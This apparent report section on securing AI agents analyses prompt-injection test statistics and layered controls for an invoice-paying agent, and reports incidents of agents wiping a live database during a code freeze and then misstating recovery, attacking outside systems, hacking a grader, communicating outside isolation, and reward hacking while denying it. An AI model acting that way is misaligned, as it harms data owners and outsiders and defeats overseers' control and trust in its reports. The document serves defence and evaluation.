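Testing by human experts is also no longer clearly the strongest test a vendor can offer. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 people for a red-teaming contest, and on a selected subset of scenarios the participants collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. OpenAI has since built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that found successful attacks against its GPT-5.1 model in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. These were different tests, so they don't show that machines now beat people in general.

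### 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, a security company, held a larger public contest in late 2025 with the UK institute, CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

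Each participant controlled part of one document, email or web page that an agent would read. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, which is more than most real attackers know. They had only one turn, so they couldn't respond to the agent within a conversation, but they could revise an attack and try again. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

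The same data can give very different rates. Participants chose which attempts to submit for judging, and they submitted 67,634:

successes per attempt = 8,648 / 271,588 ≈ 3.2%

successes per submission = 8,648 / 67,634 ≈ 12.8%

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). The 35% might matter more to a buyer whose agent faces one such scenario every day, though a vendor would naturally quote the 0.5%.

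The reported rates also depend on what counts as a successful attack. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and give no sign of it in its reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%. For an invoice agent, a payment to a thief is a loss even if the agent mentions it afterward, so the relevant rate would be nearer 16%. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because the attackers knew so much, but requiring the agent to hide the attack lowers the rates.

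When retried on other models after the contest, the 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor could therefore test a strong model with a large library of attacks that beat weaker models and truthfully report a 0% attack success rate.

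CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparisons like this can help users choose a model. That seems right for models in the same contest. Dziemian and colleagues caution against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployments, partly because effort was uneven and a few skilled people had a large influence.

The contest now recurs, which helps because attacks go out of date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026. Gray Swan is also running a three-week bug bounty, which pays people to attack agents in the software that companies use in production. The bounty's results should be more informative about deployments, because the software around a model can block actions the model attempts.

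### How far have the rates fallen?

Developers publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's are the most complete because they often include the number of attempts.

| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
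| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% at 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Injection benchmark | About 0.1% at 1 attempt, 4.8% or 6.1% at 100, depending on the thinking setting |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browser, adaptive attacker | 31.5% per attempt (0.5% with safeguards) |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6. The April results come from *Section 8*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

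If the two injection benchmarks are comparable, the attack success rate fell about 47-fold at one attempt, from 4.7% to 0.1%, but only 10- to 13-fold at 100 attempts. Both are large improvements in less than half a year. If attempts were independent, the rate for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts would have been 99%. It was 63%, so this is another case where some scenarios resisted repeated attacks.

An agent's resistance to attack depends as much on the surface as on the model. Opus 4.6 stopped every attack in the coding test, but in the graphical test it failed in most cases after 200 attempts. A company whose invoice agent clicks through a supplier's website can't rely on a result from a coding test.

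Safeguards around the model can matter even more. In Anthropic's browser tests, which VentureBeat also covered, safeguards cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. At 0.5%, an attacker would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Two results for Mythos Preview show why an attack success rate needs a date and a description of the test. In April, attackers breached Mythos Preview in 1 of 148 browser environments (0.68%). In May, the card for Opus 4.8 reported that 5.9% of attempts against Mythos Preview succeeded. If a test makes the same number of attempts in each environment, the rate per attempt can't exceed the share of environments breached, so the attacks, environments or settings must have changed between the two tests.

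OpenAI reports robustness scores, where higher is better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 against known attacks in April 2026, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for a newer model as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which arrives in outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap in an earlier model. The indirect injection score is the relevant one for the invoice agent because forged invoices are outside material.

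Newer models can still fail against new attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has a commercial reason to make this claim, but if it is right, anyone who tested that model with other benchmarks would have recorded a 0% attack success rate.

### When every attack fails

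A test with no successes still leaves room for a fairly high success rate. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996. The 500 forged invoices at the start of this section would be consistent with a success rate of up to 0.6%. At that rate, at least one of 10,000 emails would almost certainly succeed.

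Suppose the buyer of a system claimed to withstand 10,000 emails wants 95% confidence that the chance of even one successful attack among them is at most 5%. Then p, the chance that a single email succeeds, must be below about 0.0005%. To test the claim by counting alone, the vendor would need about 584,000 attempts without a successful attack, more than twice the total in Gray Swan's contest.

Repeating the same attack scenarios lowers the upper bound on the attack success rate less than the number of runs suggests. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for human approval with an automatic check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound would be 0.42%. If the ten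 runs of each scenario nearly always had the same result, there would be only about 72 independent trials, and the bound would be 4.2%.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. His attack contained no malicious instruction for the model to recognize. Even the looser bound of 4.2% was far too low for this attack, because the formula covers only attacks like those in the test. More runs of the same 72 scenarios would have lowered the bound and made it more misleading.

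Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant running Opus 4.6 that survived about 6,000 public attempts. Assuming independence, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.05% per attempt, and at that rate there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeded. The attackers a company will face may also differ from those in a large public test, since a criminal who expects to steal $5,000 might work harder than a curious volunteer. Willison thinks that developers' training has made prompt injection much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

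### What a tested tier must state

A tier based on test results should therefore state at least five things.

| What to state | Evidence that it changes the rate | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | MELON failed 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew its design | The attacker knows how the agent checks invoices but has no passwords |
| Number of attempts | Opus 4.5 went from 4.7% at one attempt to 63% at 100 | 10,000 emails over 30 days, revised after failures |
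| Goal | Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in about 16% of attempts, or 8.5% if the attack also had to stay hidden | Money reaches an unregistered account, whether or not the agent reports it |
| Defenses in place | Safeguards cut Opus 4.8's browser rate from 31.5% to 0.5% | Release 4.2 with the attached settings |
| Test date | Mythos Preview's browser results differed between April and May | The month of the test, and the attack tools that the testers used |

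The entry for attempts should also state whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario and whether testers reported every attempt or only some.

Two vendors' results can be compared if both include those five statements and their tests match. Even then, a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues write of defenses in general.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

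Every defense described so far lowers the chance that an attack fools the model. Other designs, such as a spending cap, assume that some attack will eventually succeed and limit what happens next. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes two broader rules. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data after a single injection. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of the three unless a person supervises it.

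The invoice agent has all three if it holds suppliers' bank details, reads strangers' mail and can send messages. Under Meta's rule, the company must add a human approver or remove one of the three. Removing one is usually the stronger choice because approvers easily stop checking. For example, the company could keep the bank details out of reach of the agent that reads invoices, and let that agent pass on only an amount and a supplier number.

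*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tests eight rules that software enforces each time an agent calls a tool. For example, a tool's description can't grant permission, a human approval can't replace a missing permission, and an approval works only once and only for the request it covers. The software also determines for itself which file or account a call would affect, rather than relying on the agent's description.

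In the main test, a script bypasses the model and makes the forbidden request directly, as if an attacker had already fooled the agent. Liu compared two separately built controllers, a central system called HCP and a gateway in front of the tools. Each blocked all 18 violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. The equal results suggest that the rules matter more than the controller's design, although Liu wrote both controllers and the test cases.

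The formula for clean runs isn't much use for Liu's 18 blocked attacks, where it would give an upper bound of about 17% on the attack success rate. Liu chose the cases to cover particular rules, and a software check that refuses a forbidden request will refuse the identical request the next 10,000 times. To succeed, an attacker has to find a route that the check doesn't cover or a bug in it.

Liu also ran live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. Without a controller, DeepSeek carried out four of the attackers' goals. With either controller, none of the attackers' calls went through. The rules can also block legitimate work, because permissions written for one way of doing a task may not allow a reasonable variation. When Liu loosened the permissions, four real attacks got through. The delay was negligible in one comparison, where HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file.

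The controllers were worse at stopping leaks. If an agent may read a secret and may also email an approved address, a check on each call will let it email the secret there. Limits on the whole session stopped such leaks only by refusing unrelated work too. Liu had more success giving the agent a reference to the data, called a handle, instead of the text. The agent can pass the handle to an approved tool but can't read or copy the data. In the tests, this blocked every leak through a handle without blocking the unrelated work. A handle can't protect a secret the agent has already read some other way. CaMeL, an earlier design, goes further by fixing the sequence of steps from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data, but Liu didn't test it.

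Liu's trusted components include the system that identifies callers, the approval channel, and the adapters that connect the controller to each tool. A malicious adapter running inside HCP could bypass the rules.

A tier still needs success rates for attacks that its enforced rules don't block. Software that limits the invoice agent to accounts on the supplier record won't stop a registered supplier from sending an inflated invoice, or someone from persuading the agent by email to pay a real invoice too early. Whether the agent catches these attacks depends partly on the model's judgment, so the tier should give their measured success rate, with the number of attempts and the date.

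## Failures that involve no attacker

An agent can delete data or move money by mistake, or break a rule because that is the quickest way to finish a task. Attack tests can't show what an agent does when nobody is attacking it. A baseline written only against outside attackers prevents some, but not all, of these failures.

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, but the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent had also been told to show every proposed change before making it, according to SFist (2025).

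The agent then wrote that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. But The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that would also revert database changes. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

The agent could write to the live database while it worked on the app. The freeze was an instruction, and no software enforced it. The agent ran the commands anyway, and Lemkin then relied on the agent's account of the damage. Why it ran them is unclear. It wrote in one message that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to the real cause.

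The missing requirement was for software to withdraw write access to live data during a freeze. A separate development database would also have protected the data, and Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists that separation among Replit's later fixes.

An attacker-based tier would have required these protections only if the people who wrote it had imagined an attacker who could reach the agent, for example by planting text in a file it reads. Press accounts of the incident mention no attacker. An assessor who checked for text from outsiders and found none could have approved the deployment without restricting the agent's write access.

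### Two incidents from 2026

The first failure took place during a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to several models. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026). These included one agent's attempt to contribute malicious code to a public open-source project and a campaign to manipulate a project maintainer into giving approval. No agent had to escape from the test environment, because it let agents do more than the testers intended.

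The obvious missing requirement was a list of permitted internet addresses. A tier designed around attackers might have happened to include one, since blocking unknown addresses also stops stolen data from leaving. But a tier that protects only the owner's assets wouldn't have required one here, because the people at risk were outsiders.

In the second incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was grading them, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

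The missing requirement here was isolation strong enough to contain the agents. For OpenAI the incident was an accident, and only a tier that treated the model as an adversary would clearly have required such isolation. For Hugging Face, the agents were ordinary outside attackers who stole credentials and moved between internal systems, so an attacker-based baseline applied in full.

These two incidents are weak evidence about how an invoice agent would behave, because it isn't given hacking tasks. Security executives interviewed in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) also doubted that such cases apply broadly to businesses that don't test frontier cyber models. The Replit case is closer to ordinary use.

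Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving in ordinary use, of which 622 involve destructive actions and 121 are rated severe. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

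One benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without properly doing the task. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models.

According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

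GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. But 62.8% doesn't mean that an invoice agent running on that model would cheat on most invoices. A scenario has to offer a shortcut, or there would be nothing to measure, while most real invoices probably offer none. Roughly,

cheats per day = tasks per day × share of tasks with a shortcut × cheating rate when there is one

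Suppose the agent handles 400 payments a day, 250 working days a year. The shares in the table are invented, because nobody has measured them.

| Model | Cheating rate in the test | One cheat every, if 1 payment in 1,000 has a shortcut | One cheat every, if 1 in 100,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 310 working days | 125 years |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 61 working days | 24 years |
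| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 31 working days | 12.5 years |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 working days | 2 years |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 working days | 1.6 years |

In this table, the share of tasks where breaking a rule would be quicker matters more than the choice of model. That share is unknown, but a company could estimate it by looking through past work for such cases.

The calculation also assumes that the agent cheats as often in use as in the test, which may be wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. Among agents told that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled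 "rejected".

The effect carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If several invoice agents share a log of past work, one bad entry could make all of them more likely to cheat, and deleting the entry might not undo this.

Averages can also hide a high rate of cheating in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, which would understate the risk for a company whose work resembled that one scenario. The estimates are also imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. And a test counts only the cheating that its reviewers find. NIST warns that its own cheating figures show what its transcript tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about any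 model.

Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't reliably reveal cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### Changing only the model

The tracker's figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting losses. Suppose a company switches its invoice agent from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash and keeps everything else the same, including permissions, payment limits and approvers. The agent therefore stays in the same authority tier, with the same maximum loss of $300,000. But if the test results carry over to the company's work, the agent will take a shortcut nearly 80 times as often when one is available.

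Upgrading to a newer model can also increase the risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and every action was simulated, so the result reflects the model's tendencies more than the risk to a customer. The later GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, but that test differs too much from AISI's to show whether OpenAI fixed the problem.

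A model that resists attacks well can also perform badly when there is no attacker. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, according to Faisal, yet the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. A company that chose a model only for its resistance to forged invoices could end up with one that cheats more often. Measurements of both attack resistance and cheating should therefore expire when the model changes.

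### The NIST guidance on "rogue" agents

In October 2026, NIST published guidance with the NSA and CISA on incidents of this kind. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. Headlines such as SecurityWeek's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) called the agents "rogue".

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Get the organization and its staff ready to respond |
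| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study evidence; 6. Limit and stop unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and reinforce containment before restarting any agents |
| Report | 8. Work with the people and organizations affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Publish information |

The technical controls would have helped in all three incidents. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access their tasks need, limiting communication between agents, restricting network access to a strict list of addresses where possible, and having a quick way to stop an agent. They also recommend clear instructions about the task's scope, but these can't replace the technical controls, since Lemkin's agent had clear instructions.

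Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards. The agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies give unauthorized financial transactions as an example. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, such as paying a thief after following instructions in a forged invoice, because those count as instructed. An agent that splits a $60,000 payment in two to avoid the approval limit, without being told to, has probably caused a control incident.

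If the agent misreads an amount, the mistake may not be a control incident either, because it can happen without compromising any control. It also doesn't belong in NIST's separate draft catalog of attacks (Hamin 2026, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*). NIST's general security controls cover errors, but a company that built its agent baseline from only the two newer documents could overlook ordinary mistakes.

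Incidents are also hard to sort by cause at first. When money goes missing, the company doesn't yet know whether someone tricked the agent, and it has to stop payments and save the logs either way.

In December, Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook, apparently meaning this guidance, leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties and giving them a way to report incidents, but these practices are voluntary, so victims can't insist on them.

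### Treating the model as one more adversary

A tier can cover these failures if its designers assume that the model itself is hostile, which is Wei and Xiong's class A5. A hostile model could do on purpose anything a model might do by mistake, so a defense against a hostile model also covers mistakes. The October guidance comes close to this assumption when it tells organizations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

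This approach also avoids an argument about motives. Kapoor and Narayanan write that much of the AI safety community sees the 2026 incidents as a crisis of alignment, and they look for a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's. A company can require a control that withstands a hostile model without deciding which view is right.

The main objection to requiring protection against a hostile model at low tiers is that meeting those tiers would take too much work. Consider an agent that sorts 500 emails a day into folders. A hostile model could misfile an urgent legal notice, and the only sure way to prevent that is for a person to check every email. At 20 seconds each, that takes almost three hours a day, which may be as long as sorting them by hand.

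The objection holds for the agent's judgments but is much weaker for its actions. If the sorting agent has no permission to delete or send anything, a hostile model can't do either, and withholding a permission takes very little effort. Engineers could therefore set permissions at a low tier as if the model were hostile and still accept some misfiled mail. Protecting against a hostile model takes far more work at higher tiers, where the agent needs powerful permissions to do its job and the controls around it have to withstand determined attempts to bypass them.

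A hostile-model tier also doesn't cover failures in trusted components. If an administrator mistypes a supplier's account number in the approved record, an agent that follows the record exactly will pay the wrong account.

### Writing a separate hazard list

A company can instead list the ways the deployment could cause harm without an attacker, and write a requirement for each. For a coding agent, "deletes live data" would be an obvious entry. The mail sorter's list might have three entries, so this approach takes little work at low tiers. The list can also include failures outside the model, such as the mistyped account number, as Leveson's systems view suggests it should.

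In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, similarly classes unauthorized decisions and user error as unintentional, and backdoors and data poisoning as intentional. But the same event can fall into either category. An agent may delete a database by mistake or because of an injected instruction, and two teams working from separate lists may each assume that the other has dealt with it.

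Hazard lists are also incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions, and few companies would have listed that hazard beforehand. Cloud Security Alliance's *Downwind AI Escapes* (2026) treats AI escapes as industrial accidents. If that comparison is right, hazard lists should improve as companies report accidents and near-misses, but they won't help the first company to suffer a new kind of failure.

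### Protections that work whatever the cause

The third approach requires protections that don't depend on why the agent acted. Limits cap the damage, isolation keeps the agent away from things it doesn't need, and reversibility lets people undo what it did. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly covers limiting autonomy, containing failures and recovering from mistakes.

These protections would have helped in the Replit case. Separate databases would have saved the live data whether the deletion came from a mistake, an injected instruction or a hostile model, so nobody would have needed to predict the cause.

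Reversibility helps little with leaks and payments, and it has a drawback even for deletions. Replit's rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, so a company that restores yesterday's database also loses today's legitimate changes. Someone must also know that the rollback exists, and shouldn't have to rely on the agent that caused the damage for that information.

Isolation can also fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. Detection matters even where limits hold. If the invoice agent can pay out at most $100,000 a day, noticing a problem after one day instead of three cuts the maximum loss from $300,000 to $100,000.

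*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI model evaluation group METR, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the incidents effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

The three approaches catch different failures.

| Failure | Model as an adversary | Hazard list | Protection whatever the cause |
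|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes live data during a freeze | Prevents it by removing write access | Prevents it if someone listed it | Separate databases prevent it, and backups limit the loss |
| The agent attacks an outsider's system | Prevents it if outsiders count among those the tier protects | Would probably have missed it before 2026 | A list of permitted addresses blocks most routes |
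| The agent reads $480 as $4,800 | Prevents it only if something outside the model checks the amount | A match against the purchase order catches it | A $5,000 limit lets it through |
| An administrator mistypes a supplier's account | Misses it, because the record is trusted | Confirmation with the supplier catches it | A limit only caps the loss |

Protections that work whatever the cause of a failure should come first at every tier, because they also work against attackers and the company pays for them only once. A short hazard list can then cover wrong actions that the limits allow, such as the $4,800 payment. Assuming that the model is hostile is worth the full cost where a single control prevents a loss the company can't bear. The mail sorter may have no such control. The invoice agent has at least one, the check that compares each account with the supplier record, and testers should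 try to get past it with the model's help.

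## A worked baseline for an invoice-paying agent

The three-tier baseline below is an illustration for a company that buys an invoice agent and runs both the agent and its model on the company's own servers. No standards body has adopted it, and its limits, deadlines and test results are invented. A deployment holds a tier only if it meets every requirement of that tier and of any lower tiers.

| Tier | What the agent may do |
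|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments, which a clerk releases |
| 2 | Also pay approved accounts, up to €500 per invoice and €5,000 in any 24 hours |
| 3 | Also propose new payees, each of which two people must approve |

The order follows the July advice from the Australian Signals Directorate to start with lower-risk uses.

### The threat model

| Item | For this baseline |
|---|---|
| Assets | The company's money, supplier data such as prices and bank details, and the agent's credentials |
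| Attacker | Anyone who can send emails and attachments to the accounts mailbox, knows how the agent works and sends up to 10,000 messages in 30 days, but has no access to internal systems |
| What must stay true | Money goes only to approved accounts and within the tier's limits; no email changes an approved account; supplier data and credentials stay inside the company |
| Trusted components | The payment service, which holds the list of approved accounts; the policy checker, a program that compares each request with the rules; the log store |
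| Exclusions | A dishonest employee, whom internal audit should catch, and a compromised bank, whose losses the company's contract with the bank covers |

None of the protections depend on who sent an email, so they still apply if the attacker writes from a real supplier's stolen mailbox. Neither the language model nor the clerk is a trusted component. Even if the clerk releases every draft unread, the payment service must refuse any account that isn't on the list. The clerk's review only guards against paying an approved supplier money it isn't owed, which the company can usually recover.

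### The hazard list

| Hazard | Protection |
|---|---|
| The bank confirms late and the agent pays again | The payment service refuses an invoice it has already paid |
| The agent reads €48 as €480, which is under the limit | The checker compares the amount with the purchase order |
| The agent splits an €800 invoice to get under the limit | The limit applies to the whole invoice |
| The agent cancels one supplier's payment to make room for another | The agent has no permission to cancel payments |
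| An administrator mistypes an approved account | Someone confirms each new account with the supplier |

The fourth hazard resembles an incident that the Australian Signals Directorate described in August 2026. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse that. There was no attack, and the user had wanted a booking. An invoice agent with an urgent bill and €100 left under its daily limit could take a similar shortcut if it were able to cancel payments.

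### What current guidance recommends

Most of the requirements come from the May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which contains well over a hundred recommendations. These matter most for an invoice agent:

| Area | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when the job is done. Decide on each request as it arrives |
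| Isolation | Keep agents in enclaves that can't write to the logs. Allow only approved tools, in approved versions |
| Input handling | Validate every input and filter for injected instructions. Separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" |
| Limits | Cap the agent's use of resources, and stop it from changing its own privileges |
| Logging | Record tool use in a form people can read. Hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it |
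| Stopping and recovery | Make the agent stop and ask when a situation is uncertain. Keep earlier versions to go back to |
| Evidence | Run regular penetration tests, and test whether the agent can get around its safeguards |

The agencies say that input controls only "partially mitigate" many common risks, so this baseline doesn't rely on filters to protect money.

Two other documents could help a company fill in the details. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* applies an existing set of general security controls to agents, which suits a company that already follows those controls. *AISVS*, OWASP's security verification standard for AI, has testable requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, and level 2 is for, among others, systems that handle sensitive data. The invoice agent would need level 2 even at tier 1 of this baseline, because it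 reads suppliers' bank details before it pays anyone.

### Tier 1: drafting payments

| Area | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent has its own account, which can read invoices and orders and create drafts. Its credentials expire after each batch | Testers use the credentials to try to release, edit and cancel payments |
| Isolation | The agent can't open web pages or send email, and can reach only the systems it needs for drafting | Testers try to send data out from the agent's machine |
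| Input handling | The component that reads invoices passes on only the supplier, order and invoice numbers, the amount and the due date. The payment service fills in the bank account | Testers send invoices that name other accounts, then check every draft |
| Limits | The agent creates at most 400 drafts a day | Testers request one more |
| Logging | The checker logs every request and decision, and the agent can't write to the log store | Testers try to add, change and delete entries |
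| Stopping and recovery | Any clerk can cut the agent off within a minute, and the company can restore the last approved version | A timed drill |

The input rule gives the most protection. An attacker may still use a forged invoice to take over the component that reads it, but that component cannot pass on bank account details. Each field also needs a strict format, or an attacker could put a paragraph of instructions where the invoice number should be.

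The limit on drafts keeps the clerk from being overwhelmed, but an attacker can use it to delay payments to real suppliers. An attacker who sends 10,000 forged invoices over 30 days sends about 333 a day, which could use up most of the 400 drafts. The company can reduce this risk by first drafting the invoices that match an open order.

### Tier 2: paying small invoices

| Area | Added requirement | Evidence |
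|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Each payment needs a fresh credential, which the checker issues for one invoice and one amount | Testers reuse an old credential and change the amount on a new one |
| Isolation | The agent can submit requests to the checker and payment service but can't change their code, rules or records | Testers take over the agent's machine and attack from there |
| Input handling | The invoice matches an open order and a delivery record that the attacker can't write to | Testers send false and duplicate requests straight to the checker |
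| Limits | One limit of €5,000 in any 24 hours covers all copies of the agent, along with the limit of €500 per invoice | Testers make many copies request payments at the same moment |
| Logging | Every two days, staff compare the bank's own statement with orders and deliveries | Testers send a wrong payment to another company account and see whether staff find it |
| Stopping and recovery | Payments wait four hours in a queue that a clerk can cancel. They stop if the checker or log store fails, or if 48 hours pass since the end of the last reconciled period | Testers switch off each component and skip a reconciliation |

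Testers from outside the vendor should run these tests, since the agent now moves money by itself.

The rule about fresh credentials addresses a scenario in guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. A support agent gets broad permissions at startup and keeps relying on them. An attacker then takes over an outside scheduling component, uses the agent to reach account functions that should have required a new check, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

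Australian guidance leaves some doubt about whether tier 2 is acceptable. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) amended a control in the Information Security Manual. The old version recommended that AI applications flag risky actions for human approval, with each organization defining which actions were risky. The new one recommends requiring approval before any "sensitive or high-impact actions". A company could argue that a €450 payment to a known supplier isn't high-impact. That is plausible if the company can easily bear the greatest loss calculated below, but otherwise it should stay at tier 1.

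The four-hour queue is based on another recommendation. The *Agentic AI addendum statements whole AI lifecycle*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, calls for processes that let people intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, and the delay gives a clerk time to stop it without having to approve every payment.

### Tier 3: proposing new payees

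| Area | Added requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent can propose an account but not add one. Two people approve it from separate logins | Testers try to approve with the agent's credentials, and twice from one login |
| Isolation | Each approval covers one exact account number | Testers change a digit between the two approvals |
| Input handling | An approver phones the supplier on a number that didn't come from the agent or the email | Testers plant a false number and see which one the approver calls |
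| Limits | A new account can receive €500 in total, by any route, until the supplier confirms by phone that the money arrived | Testers request €501 |
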